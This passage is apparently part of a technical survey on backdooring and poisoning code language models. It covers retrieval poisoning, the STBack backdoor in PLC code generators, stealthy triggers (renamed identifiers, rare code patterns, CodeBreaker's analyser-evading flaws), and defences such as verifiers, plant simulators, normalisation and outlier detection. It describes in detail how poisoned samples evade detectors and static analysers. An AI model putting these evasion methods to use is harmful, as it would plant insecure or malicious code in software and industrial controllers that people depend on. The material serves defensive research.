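Going from zero to nine vulnerable functions raised the share of DeepSeek-Coder's output that was vulnerable from 25% to 50%, while the output's similarity to the secure solution, measured by CrystalBLEU, went from 0.76 to 0.78. With CodeLlama, a single vulnerable function per request raised the vulnerable share from 29% to about 48%, while similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.75.

The design of the experiment probably explains why similarity scores hardly changed. The library contained the secure solution to each request, and the search model ranked the right function first 79% of the time, so the language model could often copy the reference answer. After poisoning, the language model sometimes received the vulnerable version of the same function instead. If that version lacks only a small security fix, copying it gives almost the same similarity score.

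CrystalBLEU scores depended heavily on whether the example was relevant but barely on whether it was safe. When Lin and colleagues switched to a keyword search that ranked the right function first only 14% of the time, CodeLlama's similarity score on the unpoisoned library fell from 0.77 to 0.17.

The gap is much bigger in *CodePoisonRAG* (2026). Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko altered benign functions to make 85 poisoned snippets, one for each task they expected a user to request. Qwen 3.5 9B produced the intended weakness in 68 of 85 cases. Its output had an average CodeBLEU score of 0.594 against the poisoned snippets, but only 0.169 against the benign originals.

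The two studies used different scores and made different comparisons. Lin and colleagues varied the amount of poison and compared the model's output with the secure solution each time. Gadey and colleagues left the poison in place, compared the output with both the poisoned snippet and the benign one, and found that the model followed the poisoned snippet much more closely.

A gap that wide also means the two references differ considerably. If two programs share 96% of their tokens, an output's overlap with one can differ from its overlap with the other by at most about 4 percentage points. The gap here was more than 42 points. The examples printed in the paper change a single call, but the typical poisoned snippet must have differed from its original by far more than that. Some of the difference may come from comments that Gadey and colleagues added, which falsely claimed the code was safe.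 The score of 0.169 is about what Dristi and Dwyer found for solutions to different problems, though their programs were in Python and these were in Java and C.

Even a clear gap shows only that the model copied from the snippet, and it may have copied the harmless parts and repaired the flaw. Gadey and colleagues make this point, and didn't use CodeBLEU to decide whether an attack had succeeded. When they tested a defence that adds security advice to the prompt, Qwen and Code Llama had almost identical similarity to the poisoned snippets, 0.498 and 0.499, but the attack succeeded in 34 of 85 cases with Qwen and 60 of 85 with Code Llama.

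### When a score can help

Similarity scores are more useful when code can be compared with both a safe and an unsafe version. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes using this comparison to search for copies of known vulnerabilities. It collects functions whose embeddings are close to that of a known vulnerable function, then discards any that are closer to the fixed version. This filtering can work even when all the scores are high, because it depends on which score is higher. The difference may be very small, though, and the remaining functions still need further inspection.

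The meaning of a high score also depends on the reference program. For an attacker, a similarity score of 0.98 against a benign program is an advantage. Farhad and Dass treat high similarity to a vulnerable program as a reason to inspect the code again.

Someone collecting training data usually can't make the two-way comparison, because nobody has catalogued a new payload yet. If the collector has the benign original, a line-by-line comparison shows which eight tokens are new, which is much more useful than knowing that 96% match.

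With behaviour-preserving poison, a high score can be entirely accurate, because the score never compares the labels.

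## An attack built with compiler and verifier feedback: industrial controller code

People who generate programs for industrial machinery often check them with a verifier, because a faulty program can break equipment or injure someone. They usually compile the code too, and some score its similarity to a reference solution. The STBack attack targets this kind of code with payload poison.

### How a controller runs its program

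A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small computer that runs a machine or an industrial process, such as a conveyor or a water-treatment plant. It works in short cycles called scans. In each scan it reads its sensors, runs its program once and updates its outputs, which switch motors, valves and other devices. Engineers often write the program in Structured Text, a language similar to Pascal.

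A PLC program can carry values over from one scan to the next, so its output may depend on everything that has happened since it started. This makes even tiny programs hard to test. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 301 existing programs. The median program has two inputs and gets 15 scans of testing. If both inputs are on/off signals, there are 2³⁰ possible input histories over 15 scans, or about a billion.

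A model checker is a verifier that doesn't need to go through these histories one by one. It starts from the program's initial state, meaning the starting values of all its variables, and works out every state that one scan could lead to. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no new ones. If a state breaks the specification, the tool reports the inputs that lead there. The specification is usually a list of separate properties, such as "the two motors never run at the same time". Large programs can have too many states for the tool to finish.

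Most Structured Text is proprietary, so language models have had little of it to train on and need these checks. When Siemens researchers tried Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, only 7% of its programs compiled. Compiler feedback can fix many of these failures. *AutoPLC* (2024) describes a system that gets feedback from PLC manufacturers' programming tools. On a benchmark of 914 tasks, over 90% of its programs compiled, at an average cost of $0.13 per task.

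### A pipeline that compiles and verifies

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, describe a system that turns a plain-language request into a verified program. It consists of several agents, most of them language models with an assigned role, and works like this:

1. A retrieval agent looks up relevant manuals and example programs.
2. A planning agent writes several plans and ranks them.
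3. A coding agent turns the best plan into Structured Text.
4. A compiler checks the program. If it finds errors, a debugging agent works out a fix and the compiler checks the revised program.
5. A validation agent translates the program into a form that a model checker accepts, and the model checker tests it against the properties. If the user hasn't supplied any, a language model writes them, based on the request, industry standards and general safety requirements.
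6. If a property fails, the debugging agent uses the violation to revise the program. After a set number of failed attempts, the system moves on to the next plan.

In one example, an LED should be on when button 1 is pressed and button 2 is not. The model checker confirms that whenever a scan ends with button 1 on and button 2 off, the LED is on. The generated program is correct, but a program that never turned the LED off would also satisfy this property, because it doesn't cover the other three button combinations.

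Verification was much harder to pass than compilation. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, all 23 test programs compiled, but only 8 of the 16 easy programs and 2 of the 7 harder ones also met the paper's verification standard.

Of the benchmark's 101 properties, 10 were trivial because they required the verifier to check assertions in reference programs that contained none.

### Training on code that passes

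In *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (2024), the Siemens researchers Haag, Fuchs and colleagues used checks to select training examples. They first fine-tuned Phi-3 on 1,300 examples. They took 300 from OSCAT, a public library of PLC functions, and had GPT-4 translate the other 1,000 from Python.

They then ran nine rounds of further training. In each round the model wrote 15 programs per task. A compiler rejected those with errors, and GPT-3.5 labelled the rest good or bad according to how well they did the task. The researchers paired every good program with every bad one for the same task, so five good programs and ten bad ones would give 50 pairs.

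The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the good program in each pair more likely relative to the bad one. For a task x with a good program g⁺ and a bad program g⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β [log(π(g⁺|x)/π₀(g⁺|x)) − log(π(g⁻|x)/π₀(g⁻|x))]).

Here π(g|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to program g, π₀ is the same probability under a fixed earlier copy of the model, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The checks affect the loss only by determining which program is g⁺ and which is g⁻.

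The share of programs that compiled rose from 7% to about 70%, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5. But no step in the training ran a program. The only check on behaviour was GPT-3.5's assessment, and its instructions allowed minor mistakes. If none of the 15 programs compiled, GPT-3.5 still labelled them, so code with syntax errors could count as good.

An attacker can select programs in the same way, and the small size of these datasets also helps the attacker. In a set of 1,300 examples, one poisoned sample is 0.08% of the data. That is close to the 0.1% at which Lee and colleagues measured a backdoor, though one sample may be too few for a model to learn from. Public Structured Text also comes from relatively few places. Three repositories supplied more than half the programs in Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

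### STBack

In July 2026, Xinyuan An and four co-authors published *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, which presents STBack as the first stealthy backdoor attack on language models that write PLC code. Three of the five also co-wrote the journal version of Agents4PLC, so they know how PLC code is verified.

To make the poisoned samples, the researchers insert malicious control logic into PLC programs, following six patterns designed for these controllers. An automated pipeline then refines the samples in three stages to make them harder to spot. The researchers pair each finished program with a prompt containing a trigger that looks harmless and fits the meaning of the request. They then fine-tune a model on these pairs.

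The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate (the share of triggered requests that led to malicious code) of 82.92% across several models. It also reports that the malicious code had over 95% semantic similarity to benign code and passed quality validation, and that existing defences did not work against the trigger.

The similarity figure is weak evidence of stealth, as the scores for vulnerable functions and their patches showed. The trigger's harmless appearance is a bigger problem for defenders. A filter for odd words in prompts is unlikely to catch it, and checks on the finished program don't examine the prompt. If engineers would naturally write the trigger, it could also activate the backdoor without further action by the attacker, as the formatting style in *Poison with Style* does.

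An attacker who fine-tunes and publishes the model doesn't need to get the training data past a collector's checks, but refining the samples could still help. The first check that matters is then on the code the model writes for a customer, and a model trained on malicious programs that pass such checks will probably write similar programs.

### What passing a verifier means here

"Quality validation" can cover several kinds of check. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming*, for instance, includes BLEU, the token-matching score, in its layered validation of PLC code. Malicious logic can easily pass a compiler's checks, but a model checker's are harder to pass.

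If a property forbids what the malicious logic does, a sound model checker that finishes will reject the program. A malicious program can therefore pass such a check only if the properties don't cover the changed behaviour, the tool fails to reach a verdict, the translated program differs from the original, or the pass mark allows some failures. STBack's ability to pass validation is thus evidence of how much the validation leaves unchecked, and the attack wouldn't pass at a plant whose engineers had written a property forbidding the malicious behaviour.

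In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found all but one of these problems in benchmarks for ordinary generated code. They used a later version of the Agents4PLC benchmark, and PLC engineers who audited it found defects in the properties for 43 of its 117 tasks. Later reviews corrected wrong constants, contradictions, duplicates and tautologies. A tautology is true of every program, so proving one gives no information about the code.

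Even after these repairs, a program counts as verified if it satisfies at least 80% of its properties, a threshold taken from Agents4PLC. The repaired benchmark has 607 properties, about five per task, and a program with five properties can violate one and still pass. The threshold is reasonable for comparing code generators, but it would be a poor screen for malicious logic, which may need to violate only one property.

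The model checker also often failed to determine whether a program satisfied a property. Tu and colleagues ran it on 1,293 programs with 6,672 properties in total, and about 23% of the results were inconclusive. For the 32 programs that used a standard timer, all 174 results were inconclusive, mostly because the tools didn't support the necessary patterns or couldn't translate the code. Tu and colleagues count inconclusive results as failures, but a collector who rejected only proven violations would accept all 32 programs without having verified any of their properties.

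Having a language model write the properties adds another problem, because it may misread the request the same way in both the program and the properties. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PLCWorld* from their version of Agents4PLC, where the task was to hand a workpiece to a receiver. The generated program waited for the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before releasing it, and the generated properties required the same order. The program passed the model checker, but in the plant the machine waited forever, because the receiver can't confirm until the workpiece has been released.

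If a backdoored model wrote both the program and the properties used to verify it, the trigger would be in the request that produced both, and there would be even less reason to trust the properties to cover the malicious logic. Having an engineer write the properties, or at least a model not derived from the backdoored one, would give some protection.

### Similar text, different behaviour

Tu and colleagues also compared what programs look like with what they do. They adapted 65 tasks from descriptions of ten industrial plants and had four systems, using seven language models, write control logic for the tasks. They gave each program two scores out of 100.

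The static score is the percentage of checks on the program's text that pass, such as whether it calls a required function or contains the right constant. The runtime score measures how much of the program's recorded output exactly matches that of a hidden reference program. Both programs run in up to six scenarios, including normal operation and sensor readings beyond their limits.

| System | Static, average of seven models | Runtime, average of seven models | Static, GPT-5.5 | Runtime, GPT-5.5 |
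|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 75.7 | 22.4 | 86.3 | 54.5 |
| AutoPLC | 74.0 | 31.4 | 88.8 | 61.1 |
| Agents4PLC | 71.7 | 30.3 | 88.6 | 63.6 |
| SemaPLC, their own system | 81.6 | 52.2 | 84.1 | 65.4 |

On average, the three older systems have nearly the same static score, but LLM4PLC, which has the highest of the three, has the lowest runtime score. These averages exaggerate the gap between static and runtime scores, because a program that doesn't compile scores zero at runtime but can still have a high static score. This has little effect on the GPT-5.5 results, where at least 98.5% of programs compiled. The gap there is smaller but still at least 18 points for every system, and SemaPLC has the lowest static score and the highest runtime score.

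Nobody planted these errors. Adding malicious lines to a correct program would probably barely affect its static score, because they leave the required calls and constants in place.

Running a program can expose faults that a compiler accepts. In one refinery task, low flow should set a control output to 500 and a faulty sensor should set it to 2,500. SemaPLC's draft compiled but gave 2,500 in both cases. The system found the error by forcing the low-flow signal on and checking the output, then repaired the code. It tested low flow because the request included that condition, but a request wouldn't include the condition that activates hidden logic.

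When a test checks a program's outputs also affects which failures it catches. Chen and colleagues compared each program's outputs with a reference program's after every scan. About 84% of the programs generated by existing methods compiled and 72% behaved correctly throughout, so roughly one in seven of those that compiled then failed. Of the 157 failures the researchers analyzed for timing, checking only the final scan would have missed 98, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

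One of these programs should have shifted a row of four bits by one place, but copied the new bit into all four positions. Its outputs were wrong for two scans, until a reset cleared them. On a real machine, even such a brief error may start a motor or open a valve.

Even tests that check every scan cover very little of a controller's working life. The benchmark's tests run for a total of 61,424 scans across 301 programs, which is about ten minutes of operation if a scan takes 10 milliseconds.

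Recordings from a working plant are longer, but they contain only what happened there. *Trace2ST* (2026) uses such recordings to reconstruct lost PLC programs, and warns that a program can match a recording by coincidence. Two methods that don't use a language model fitted the recordings they were given but scored only 0.40 on others, against 0.94 for the language model's programs. Replaying old recordings would also miss malicious logic triggered by a situation the plant has never been in.

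### What a simulated plant adds

Kim and colleagues connect the program to a simulated plant, so that its outputs affect what its sensors report next. If C is the program's stored state, X its inputs, Y its outputs, P the state of the plant and θ the outside conditions, each scan works like this:

(Cₜ₊₁, Yₜ) = Exec(Cₜ, Xₜ)

Pₜ₊₁ = F(Pₜ, Yₜ, θₜ)

Xₜ₊₁ = H(Pₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

Exec runs the program, F moves the machinery and H computes the new sensor readings. A test that uses only fixed inputs leaves out F and H, so it can't show the physical result of a command. One generated program closed a gripper, waited a fixed time and then raised a lift. The commands were in the right order, but if the gripper was slow, the lift went up without the workpiece.

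The main advantage of a simulation against STBack's kind of payload is that its safety rules describe the machinery and don't depend on properties that a language model wrote for the program. The tester also doesn't need to know the trigger or recognise the malicious lines. To test their rules, Kim and colleagues built 542 programs that each broke a particular rule, and the simulator caught every program under at least one of its test conditions. Of these PLC benchmarks, this one comes closest to testing planted faults. But Kim and colleagues knew which rule each program would break, and they built none of them to hide from the test conditions.

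The simulator has only 473 combinations of task and test condition across its 100 tasks, so it can still miss logic that activates only under other conditions. Kim and colleagues also have not compared its plant models with measurements from real equipment.

A simulation can also find a safety violation without revealing that someone planted it. In the hardest motion-control tasks, programs that GPT-5.5 wrote without any attack broke a safety rule in 65% of the cases that ran. An engineer who saw a backdoored model's program do the same would have good reason to assume it was an ordinary mistake, fix that program and keep using the model.

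## Experiments with poisoned code that behaves exactly like the original

STBack puts malicious logic into the program, so a verifier with the right specification can reject it. In a behaviour-preserving attack, the attacker instead replaces a program x and its label y with (t(x), r(y)), where t adds a trigger without changing what the program does and r falsifies the label. Because t(x) behaves exactly like x, a verifier has no malicious behaviour to detect.

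Even a perfect equivalence checker, a tool that can always tell whether two programs behave alike, would pass the poisoned code, because the original x and the poisoned version t(x) are equivalent.

Such a tool could still help by exposing contradictory labels. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi added altered copies to their training data and kept the originals. If an attacker did the same to a defect-detection dataset, the tool would find pairs of equivalent programs with opposite labels. It would find no such pairs if the attacker replaced the originals, as Lee and colleagues did.

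Collectors can also check the labels directly, but that is hard when the right label is uncertain. Several of these experiments use Devign, a dataset of C functions labelled as defective or not. When Ye and colleagues trained CodeBERT, a small code model, on the clean version, it agreed with the labels on only 63.6% of the test functions. A collector who reviewed every disagreement with a model like that would review over a third of the data, almost all of it unpoisoned.

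### From inserted code to altered names

In 2020, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi trained models to predict a method's name from its body, using roughly 400,000 to 500,000 Java or Python methods. The trigger was a piece of dead code, which was either the same in every poisoned sample or drawn at random from a small grammar. With 1% of the data poisoned, the models gave the attacker's chosen name for 93.6% to 99.9% of methods containing the trigger, and varying the dead code made little difference. A payload that depended on the correct answer was much harder to teach. When the attacker wanted the correct name with an extra word in front, the success rate never exceeded 69.8%, even with 10% of the data poisoned.

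Deleting dead code before training would remove only some of these triggers, because compilers miss many conditions that are never true.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, used compilability as an explicit measure of a poisoned sample's quality. They compared their attack, CodePoisoner, with an older one, designed for ordinary text, that inserts a meaningless word at a random position in the input. All 2,000 CodePoisoner samples they checked were well-formed code, but none of the 500 from the older attack were, so a filter that rejected malformed code caught every sample from the older attack and none from CodePoisoner. With 2% of the training data poisoned, CodePoisoner's average success rate across three tasks was 98.3%.

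CodePoisoner's test for "compilable" code used a parser, which checks a program's grammar but not, for example, whether it declares its variables, so a program could pass and still fail to compile. CodePoisoner also allows a poisoned program to behave differently from the original, on the grounds that nobody needs to run training samples. One version inserts statements that a language model writes to suit the surrounding code, and these may well change what the program does. A collector who runs the samples might catch some of the poisoned ones.

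*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented BadCode, an attack that slightly alters the name of a function or variable and adds no new code. It targets search models that rank code by how well it fits a written request. The attacker picks a common word, finds harmless training functions whose descriptions contain it, and alters a name in each. The model learns to associate the altered names with the word. The attacker can then give vulnerable code the same kind of name, and the model will rank it higher whenever a request contains the word.

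Every training label in this attack accurately describes its function, so even a collector who rewrote all the descriptions from scratch would find nothing wrong. The harm comes entirely from which functions have the altered name.

With 5% to 12% of the training data poisoned, BadCode moved vulnerable functions from an average position 47% of the way down the search results to 11%. An older attack using dead code moved them to 28%. Few developers would scroll down even to the 11% position, and BadCode brought functions from the middle of the list into the top five in only 1.6% of searches. It was much more effective when the function was already near the top, moving it from eleventh place into the top ten 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the dead-code attack. The poisoned functions' embeddings had a similarity of over 0.99 to the originals, as one would expect when only one name had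 changed.

Names also work well as triggers when an attacker can poison very few samples. When Lee and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a defect detector's data, the poison raised the success rate of the always-false conditional by only 14 points and that of another of their three dead-code triggers by 18. Attacks that used a renamed function as the trigger succeeded 92.8% of the time. The poison would account for more than 35 of those points even if an unpoisoned model missed as many defects in renamed functions as in functions with either of those two dead-code triggers.

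If every poisoned sample contains the same trigger, a defender who finds one can search for the rest. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with Afraidoor, an attack that chooses different names for every sample. It uses a small stand-in model to find names that push the model's output towards the attacker's target. The poisoned samples then share no trigger text, and to a model they resemble ordinary samples that have the target output.

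In tests, spectral signatures, a method that looks for outliers in a model's internal representations, found 1.4% of the samples poisoned by Afraidoor when the task was to summarise code and 29.8% when the task was to name methods. The method found between 74.5% and 95.0% of the samples poisoned with dead-code triggers.

These detection rates depend heavily on the experiment. In code search, Sun and colleagues found that spectral signatures caught under 10% of the samples from both BadCode and the dead-code attack, so BadCode's subtler trigger gave it little advantage there. When Ye and colleagues tried spectral signatures on Afraidoor's samples with the CodeT5 model, they caught 82%. So a low detection rate in one paper is weak evidence that a trigger is stealthy in general.

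### Rare ways of writing ordinary code

Programming languages usually offer several ways to write the same thing, such as a loop, and programmers use some of them far more than others. The attack that Ye and colleagues published in December 2025 replaces a common form with a rare equivalent throughout each poisoned sample, and the rare form is the trigger. Removing dead code doesn't remove the trigger, because the rare form is working code.

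They catalogued 25 patterns of nine types and used two measures to choose among them. The first, pattern prevalence, is the share of ordinary programs that contain the pattern. They estimated it from an earlier version of The Stack and looked for patterns found in fewer than 10% of programs.

A little arithmetic shows why rarity matters. If q is the prevalence and ρ the poisoning rate, then among all the training programs that contain the pattern, the poisoned share is

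ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)q).

At a poisoning rate of 5%, if a pattern occurs in 1% of ordinary programs, 84% of the training programs that contain it are poisoned, so it predicts the false label very well. If the pattern occurs in 60% of ordinary programs, the share is 8%, which gives the model little basis for associating the pattern with the label. In the experiments, the attack's average success rate fell below 50% when the pattern's prevalence reached 60%.

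The second measure, trigger sensitivity, is how quickly a model learns the trigger. If L₁ is the average loss on the poisoned samples after one pass through the training data and Lₖ the loss after k passes, usually two or three, then

TS = (L₁ − Lₖ) / L₁.

Across 15 triggers, sensitivity had a correlation of 0.84 with the final success rate in clone detection (deciding whether two programs do the same thing) and 0.79 in defect detection. This correlation is expected, since a low loss on poisoned samples means that the model is already producing the output the attacker wants. But sensitivity doesn't always predict success, as one trigger had a sensitivity of 0.72 in clone detection and a success rate of zero.

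The full evaluation covered five tasks and six languages. These are the results for CodeBERT on four of the tasks, where the ordinary score is accuracy for defect detection, F1 (which combines precision and recall) for clone detection, and CodeBLEU for the other two:

| Task | Ordinary score, clean model | Ordinary score, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 1% poisoned | Attack success, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
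| Clone detection | 93.18 | 92.81 | 93.72% | 98.86% |
| Defect detection | 63.61 | 63.14 | 70.46% | 93.17% |
| Translation between languages | 79.24 | 79.11 | 78.31% | 96.24% |
| Code repair | 89.37 | 88.13 | 97.65% | 99.68% |

With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on each of the first four tasks. Ordinary performance fell by less than 1% on three of them but by 1.24 points on code repair, although the paper reports a loss of under 1%. On the fifth task, summarising code in four languages, success rates ranged from 89.6% to 98.6% with 10% of the data poisoned. With CodeT5 and the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder, also at 10% poisoning, success rates on the first four tasks ranged from 92.3% to 99.9%.

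The subtler trigger needs more poisoned samples. In defect detection at 1% poisoning, dead code succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the rare patterns. Combining two patterns into one trigger narrows the gap. In one set of tests at 1%, patterns that averaged 9% and 32% success alone averaged 66% together. Small differences between these figures may not be meaningful, because the paper's experiments give success rates from 59% to 86% for one trigger with the same model, dataset and 1% poisoning rate.

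Rare patterns were harder to detect than the older triggers. Four automated detectors found an average of 18.4% of the rare-pattern samples with CodeT5 and 21.1% with StarCoder, compared with averages between 52% and 66% for the three older attacks. The abstract says that detection rates were on average over 25.13% lower for rare patterns, but the results section gives 25.13% as an upper limit on their average detection rate.

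With CodeT5, the detectors also flagged 8.7% of the clean samples on average. In a dataset of 10,000 samples, 1,000 of them poisoned, a detector with these rates would remove 184 poisoned samples and 787 clean ones. Human reviewers did better, but they too found the rare patterns hardest to spot.

### Harming a model without a trigger or a false label

Poison that preserves behaviour can also make a model worse overall. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose this as protection for people who publish code but don't want anyone to train on it. Their tool, FunPoison, inserts short fragments that compile and run without affecting the result, and that contain no trigger or payload. Developers can use the code as normal, but a model trained on it should end up no better than before, or worse.

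The main experiment fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on 100,000 Java functions. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 31% of 164 programming problems on the first attempt. It solved 38% after fine-tuning on clean code, and 20% when 10% of the functions were poisoned. CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters, scored 31% after clean fine-tuning and 23% after poisoned fine-tuning.

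These samples are plain functions with no separate label, so the code is both the input and the correct answer. A model trained on working code that contains useless fragments therefore learns to write them. This means behaviour-preserving poison can harm a model even when the code is unlabelled, at least during fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues leave open whether it would work in training from scratch.

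When the researchers put the fragments inside branches that never run, a model trained on 10% poisoned data scored 38%, the same as a model trained on clean data. They concluded that the harm comes from placing the fragments on paths that execute. But training doesn't run the code, so the model can only be responding to differences in the text. Perhaps it learns the never-true condition and its contents as a separate unit, which it can leave out when writing its own code.

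All 984 poisoned programs in one test compiled, and their outputs matched those of the clean versions. The researchers also poisoned 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, and the library passed all 57,764 of its unit tests. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, raised the same alerts on clean and poisoned code with 33 rules switched on, including all its rules for redundant and dead code. This is a more serious failure than that of the compiler or the tests, because the poisoned fragments are useless code, which CodeQL is partly designed to find.

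Tools for removing poisoned data lowered the poisoning rate but also discarded many clean functions. When 10% of the functions were poisoned, KillBadCode, a filter designed for code, removed 41% of the poisoned functions and 24% of the clean ones, which lowered the rate only to 7.9%. Activation clustering, an older method, removed 72% of the poisoned functions and 42% of the clean ones, which lowered the rate to 5.1%.

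FunPoison needs far more poisoned data than a backdoor does. Its effect became clear when 10% of the dataset was poisoned. An owner can easily poison that much of their own code, but it would be hard for an outsider trying to sabotage a collection drawn from millions of repositories. The experiments cover only Java, and Xiao and colleagues say that the poison is "not theoretically unremovable".

### Rewriting all code in one style

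If a trigger is an unusual way of writing something, a collector could normalise all the code, rewriting it in a standard way before training, without knowing which samples are poisoned. A normaliser n defeats a trigger t if n(t(x)) = n(x), meaning that the program x comes out the same with or without the trigger. The false label is still there, but the model has no trigger to connect it with, so the poisoned sample becomes an ordinary mislabelled one.

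No normaliser can remove every possible trigger. If one gave two programs the same text exactly when they behave the same, you could use it to check whether any two programs are equivalent by normalising both and comparing the results. Such a check is impossible for the same reason that a general tool for detecting wrong values is. Real normalisers each cover a limited range of variation.

Formatters protect against the fewest attacks, because they change only spacing and line breaks. Xiao and colleagues ran a formatter over FunPoison's output, and models trained on the result still did worse than the original model. Standardising the names of all the functions and variables that a program defines would remove the triggers of BadCode and Afraidoor. But it would probably also make the code worse training data, because models learn a lot about what code is for from its names, and a model trained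 to write code would learn to use the standardised ones.

Rules that standardise code constructs can work very well if they cover the construct used as the trigger. Ye and colleagues tested this on a loop-based trigger that succeeded 89.1% of the time at 5% poisoning. Rewriting the relevant construct in a different form cut the success rate to 7.2% and slightly raised the model's accuracy. Standardising an unrelated feature left the success rate at 89.0%. When the standard form was the trigger itself, the success rate rose to 99.2%.

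That last result is hard to reconcile with their own finding about prevalence. If normalisation puts the pattern into every file, most files that contain it have true labels, so its connection with the false label should weaken. In any case, a collector can easily avoid the problem by standardising on the most common form of each construct, since an attacker needs a rare one.

Triggers that combine two patterns are more resilient. For one such trigger, average success across three poisoning rates was 75% with both patterns present, 74% without the weaker one and 35% without the stronger one. A normaliser that covered all nine types in the catalogue should remove both patterns, but the catalogue is only a sample, and Ye and colleagues expect there to be many more variations.

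A language model can rewrite code without a list of rules. Ye and colleagues had ten models rewrite poisoned code in a standard style, using 100 samples from each type of attack, and counted how often the trigger disappeared. On average, the models disrupted 97.03% of the older triggers but only 63.45% of the rare patterns. Results on the rare patterns ranged from 48.17% for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters to 76.67% for Llama 3 with 70 billion, though model size did not predict performance well.

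Removing 63% of the triggers may not stop the attack. It would cut a poisoning rate of 5% to an effective 1.8%, and CodeBERT learned these backdoors with success rates of 70% to 98% at a poisoning rate of just 1%. Removing 97% of the triggers would leave an effective rate of about 0.15%, at which an attack would be much less reliable. These are only estimates, because the experiment measured how many triggers survived and didn't include training new models on the rewritten code.

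FunPoison was much harder to remove by rewriting. Xiao and colleagues gave 500 poisoned samples to GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama. GPT-4 removed the poison from 6% of them and CodeLlama from 7%. A rewriting model can safely delete a branch that never runs, but FunPoison's fragments run and appear to use their variables, so a cautious rewrite may keep them. Both models are old, and current ones might do considerably better.

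The other objection to rewriting is the computing time it takes. Xiao and colleagues report times of 70 seconds for GPT-4 and 76 for CodeLlama, but do not specify whether this is per function or for all 500. At GPT-4's speed, rewriting their 100,000 functions one after another would take 81 days in the first case and about four hours in the second. Four hours is practical for a fine-tuning set of that size, but even at that speed, the 43.9 billion files in *The Stack v3* would take nearly 200 years of computing time. Rewriting can also introduce bugs, so the collector would have to retest the code. Ye and colleagues recommend fast, rule-based normalisers for large collections, together with statistics on which coding styles are normal, so that a collector can notice when a rare style starts to appear alongside a particular label.

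## Experiments with insecure code: analysers, test benches and model benchmarks

Rewriting training code in a standard style can remove a trigger, but it usually leaves an insecure program insecure. Code checks can therefore detect payload poison, and defenders have more than one chance to do so. A collector can search the training files, and a developer can search the code that the trained model writes. Prospective users can also test the model on standard programming tasks.

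### Rules for known mistakes

A static analyser checks code against a list of rules, each describing one kind of mistake. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the rules for 247 vulnerabilities into three groups. Some rules match text, such as the name of an outdated function. Others look for an unsafe value, such as an encryption key that is too short. The rest follow data through the program, for example from a web form to the page that displays it.

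All these rules describe what unsafe code usually looks like, but code can do the same unsafe thing while looking different. For example, a rule that flags division by zero whenever the number 0 follows a division sign would catch 1/0. It would miss 1/n when n is 0, unless the tool could work out the value of n, which no tool can do for every program. The tool's developers could flag every division by a variable, but then nearly all the warnings would be false. Narrow rules are a sensible choice for catching honest mistakes, because programmers don't disguise those.

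Attacks on code completion models have developed largely in response to these tools. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to suggest insecure code by putting that code in its training files where an analyser can find it. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani and colleagues moved the insecure code to places that analysers generally ignore. Their first attack, Covert, puts the code in documentation strings. Their second, TrojanPuzzle, does the same but leaves out part of the code, so no training file contains the complete flaw.

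Yan, Wang and colleagues point out that both attacks have weaknesses. A collector who strips comments and documentation also removes the payload. When the trigger works, the model writes ordinary insecure code, which an analyser can catch before the developer uses it.

Their own attack, CodeBreaker, puts the flaw in working code and has GPT-4 revise it until the checks stop reporting it. To compare the attacks, they fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, 160 of which (0.2%) came from the attacker. They then gave it 40 unfinished files containing the trigger and asked for ten completions of each. The flaw was an unsafe way of filling in a web page template. These are each attack's best results with a trigger made of ordinary text:

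| Attack | Check on the model's output | Insecure completions out of 400 | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly insecure training code | Analysers or GPT-4 | 162 | 0 |
| Covert | Analysers or GPT-4 | 32 | 0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | Analysers or GPT-4 | 45 | 0 |
| CodeBreaker, version aimed at analysers | Analysers | 178 | 178 |
| CodeBreaker, version aimed at GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 185 | 185 |

Even at its best, the attack succeeded in under half of the completions. It was also less selective with other triggers. When the trigger was a line of code, up to 80 of 400 completions were insecure without it, although this fell to 12 after two more passes through the training data. A developer who kept getting unsafe suggestions in ordinary work might well become suspicious.

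Even analysers that the attacker never consulted missed most of the flawed samples in the CodeBreaker experiments. For 15 different flaws, Yan, Wang and colleagues revised samples using feedback from Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code, then tested them on SonarCloud and CodeQL. SonarCloud missed 99% of them on average, over the 13 flaws for which it had a rule. CodeQL missed 94%. It did best on a flaw that makes a program trust an unknown server, catching 38% of those samples.

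These analysers seem to have a lot in common. A private check as weak as CodeQL was here could even raise the share of poison in the data if it rejected more than 6% of the benign files.

In 10 of the 75 combinations of analyser and flaw, the analyser had no rule for the flaw, so it would have missed the flaw even in the original, undisguised code.

The attackers had to change the code to get it past the analysers. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged syntax tree, the samples revised to pass analysers averaged about 0.76 across the 15 flaws, and those revised to pass GPT-4 averaged about 0.46. Code changed this much may look odd to a human reader, though most programmers in the paper's small user study accepted it.

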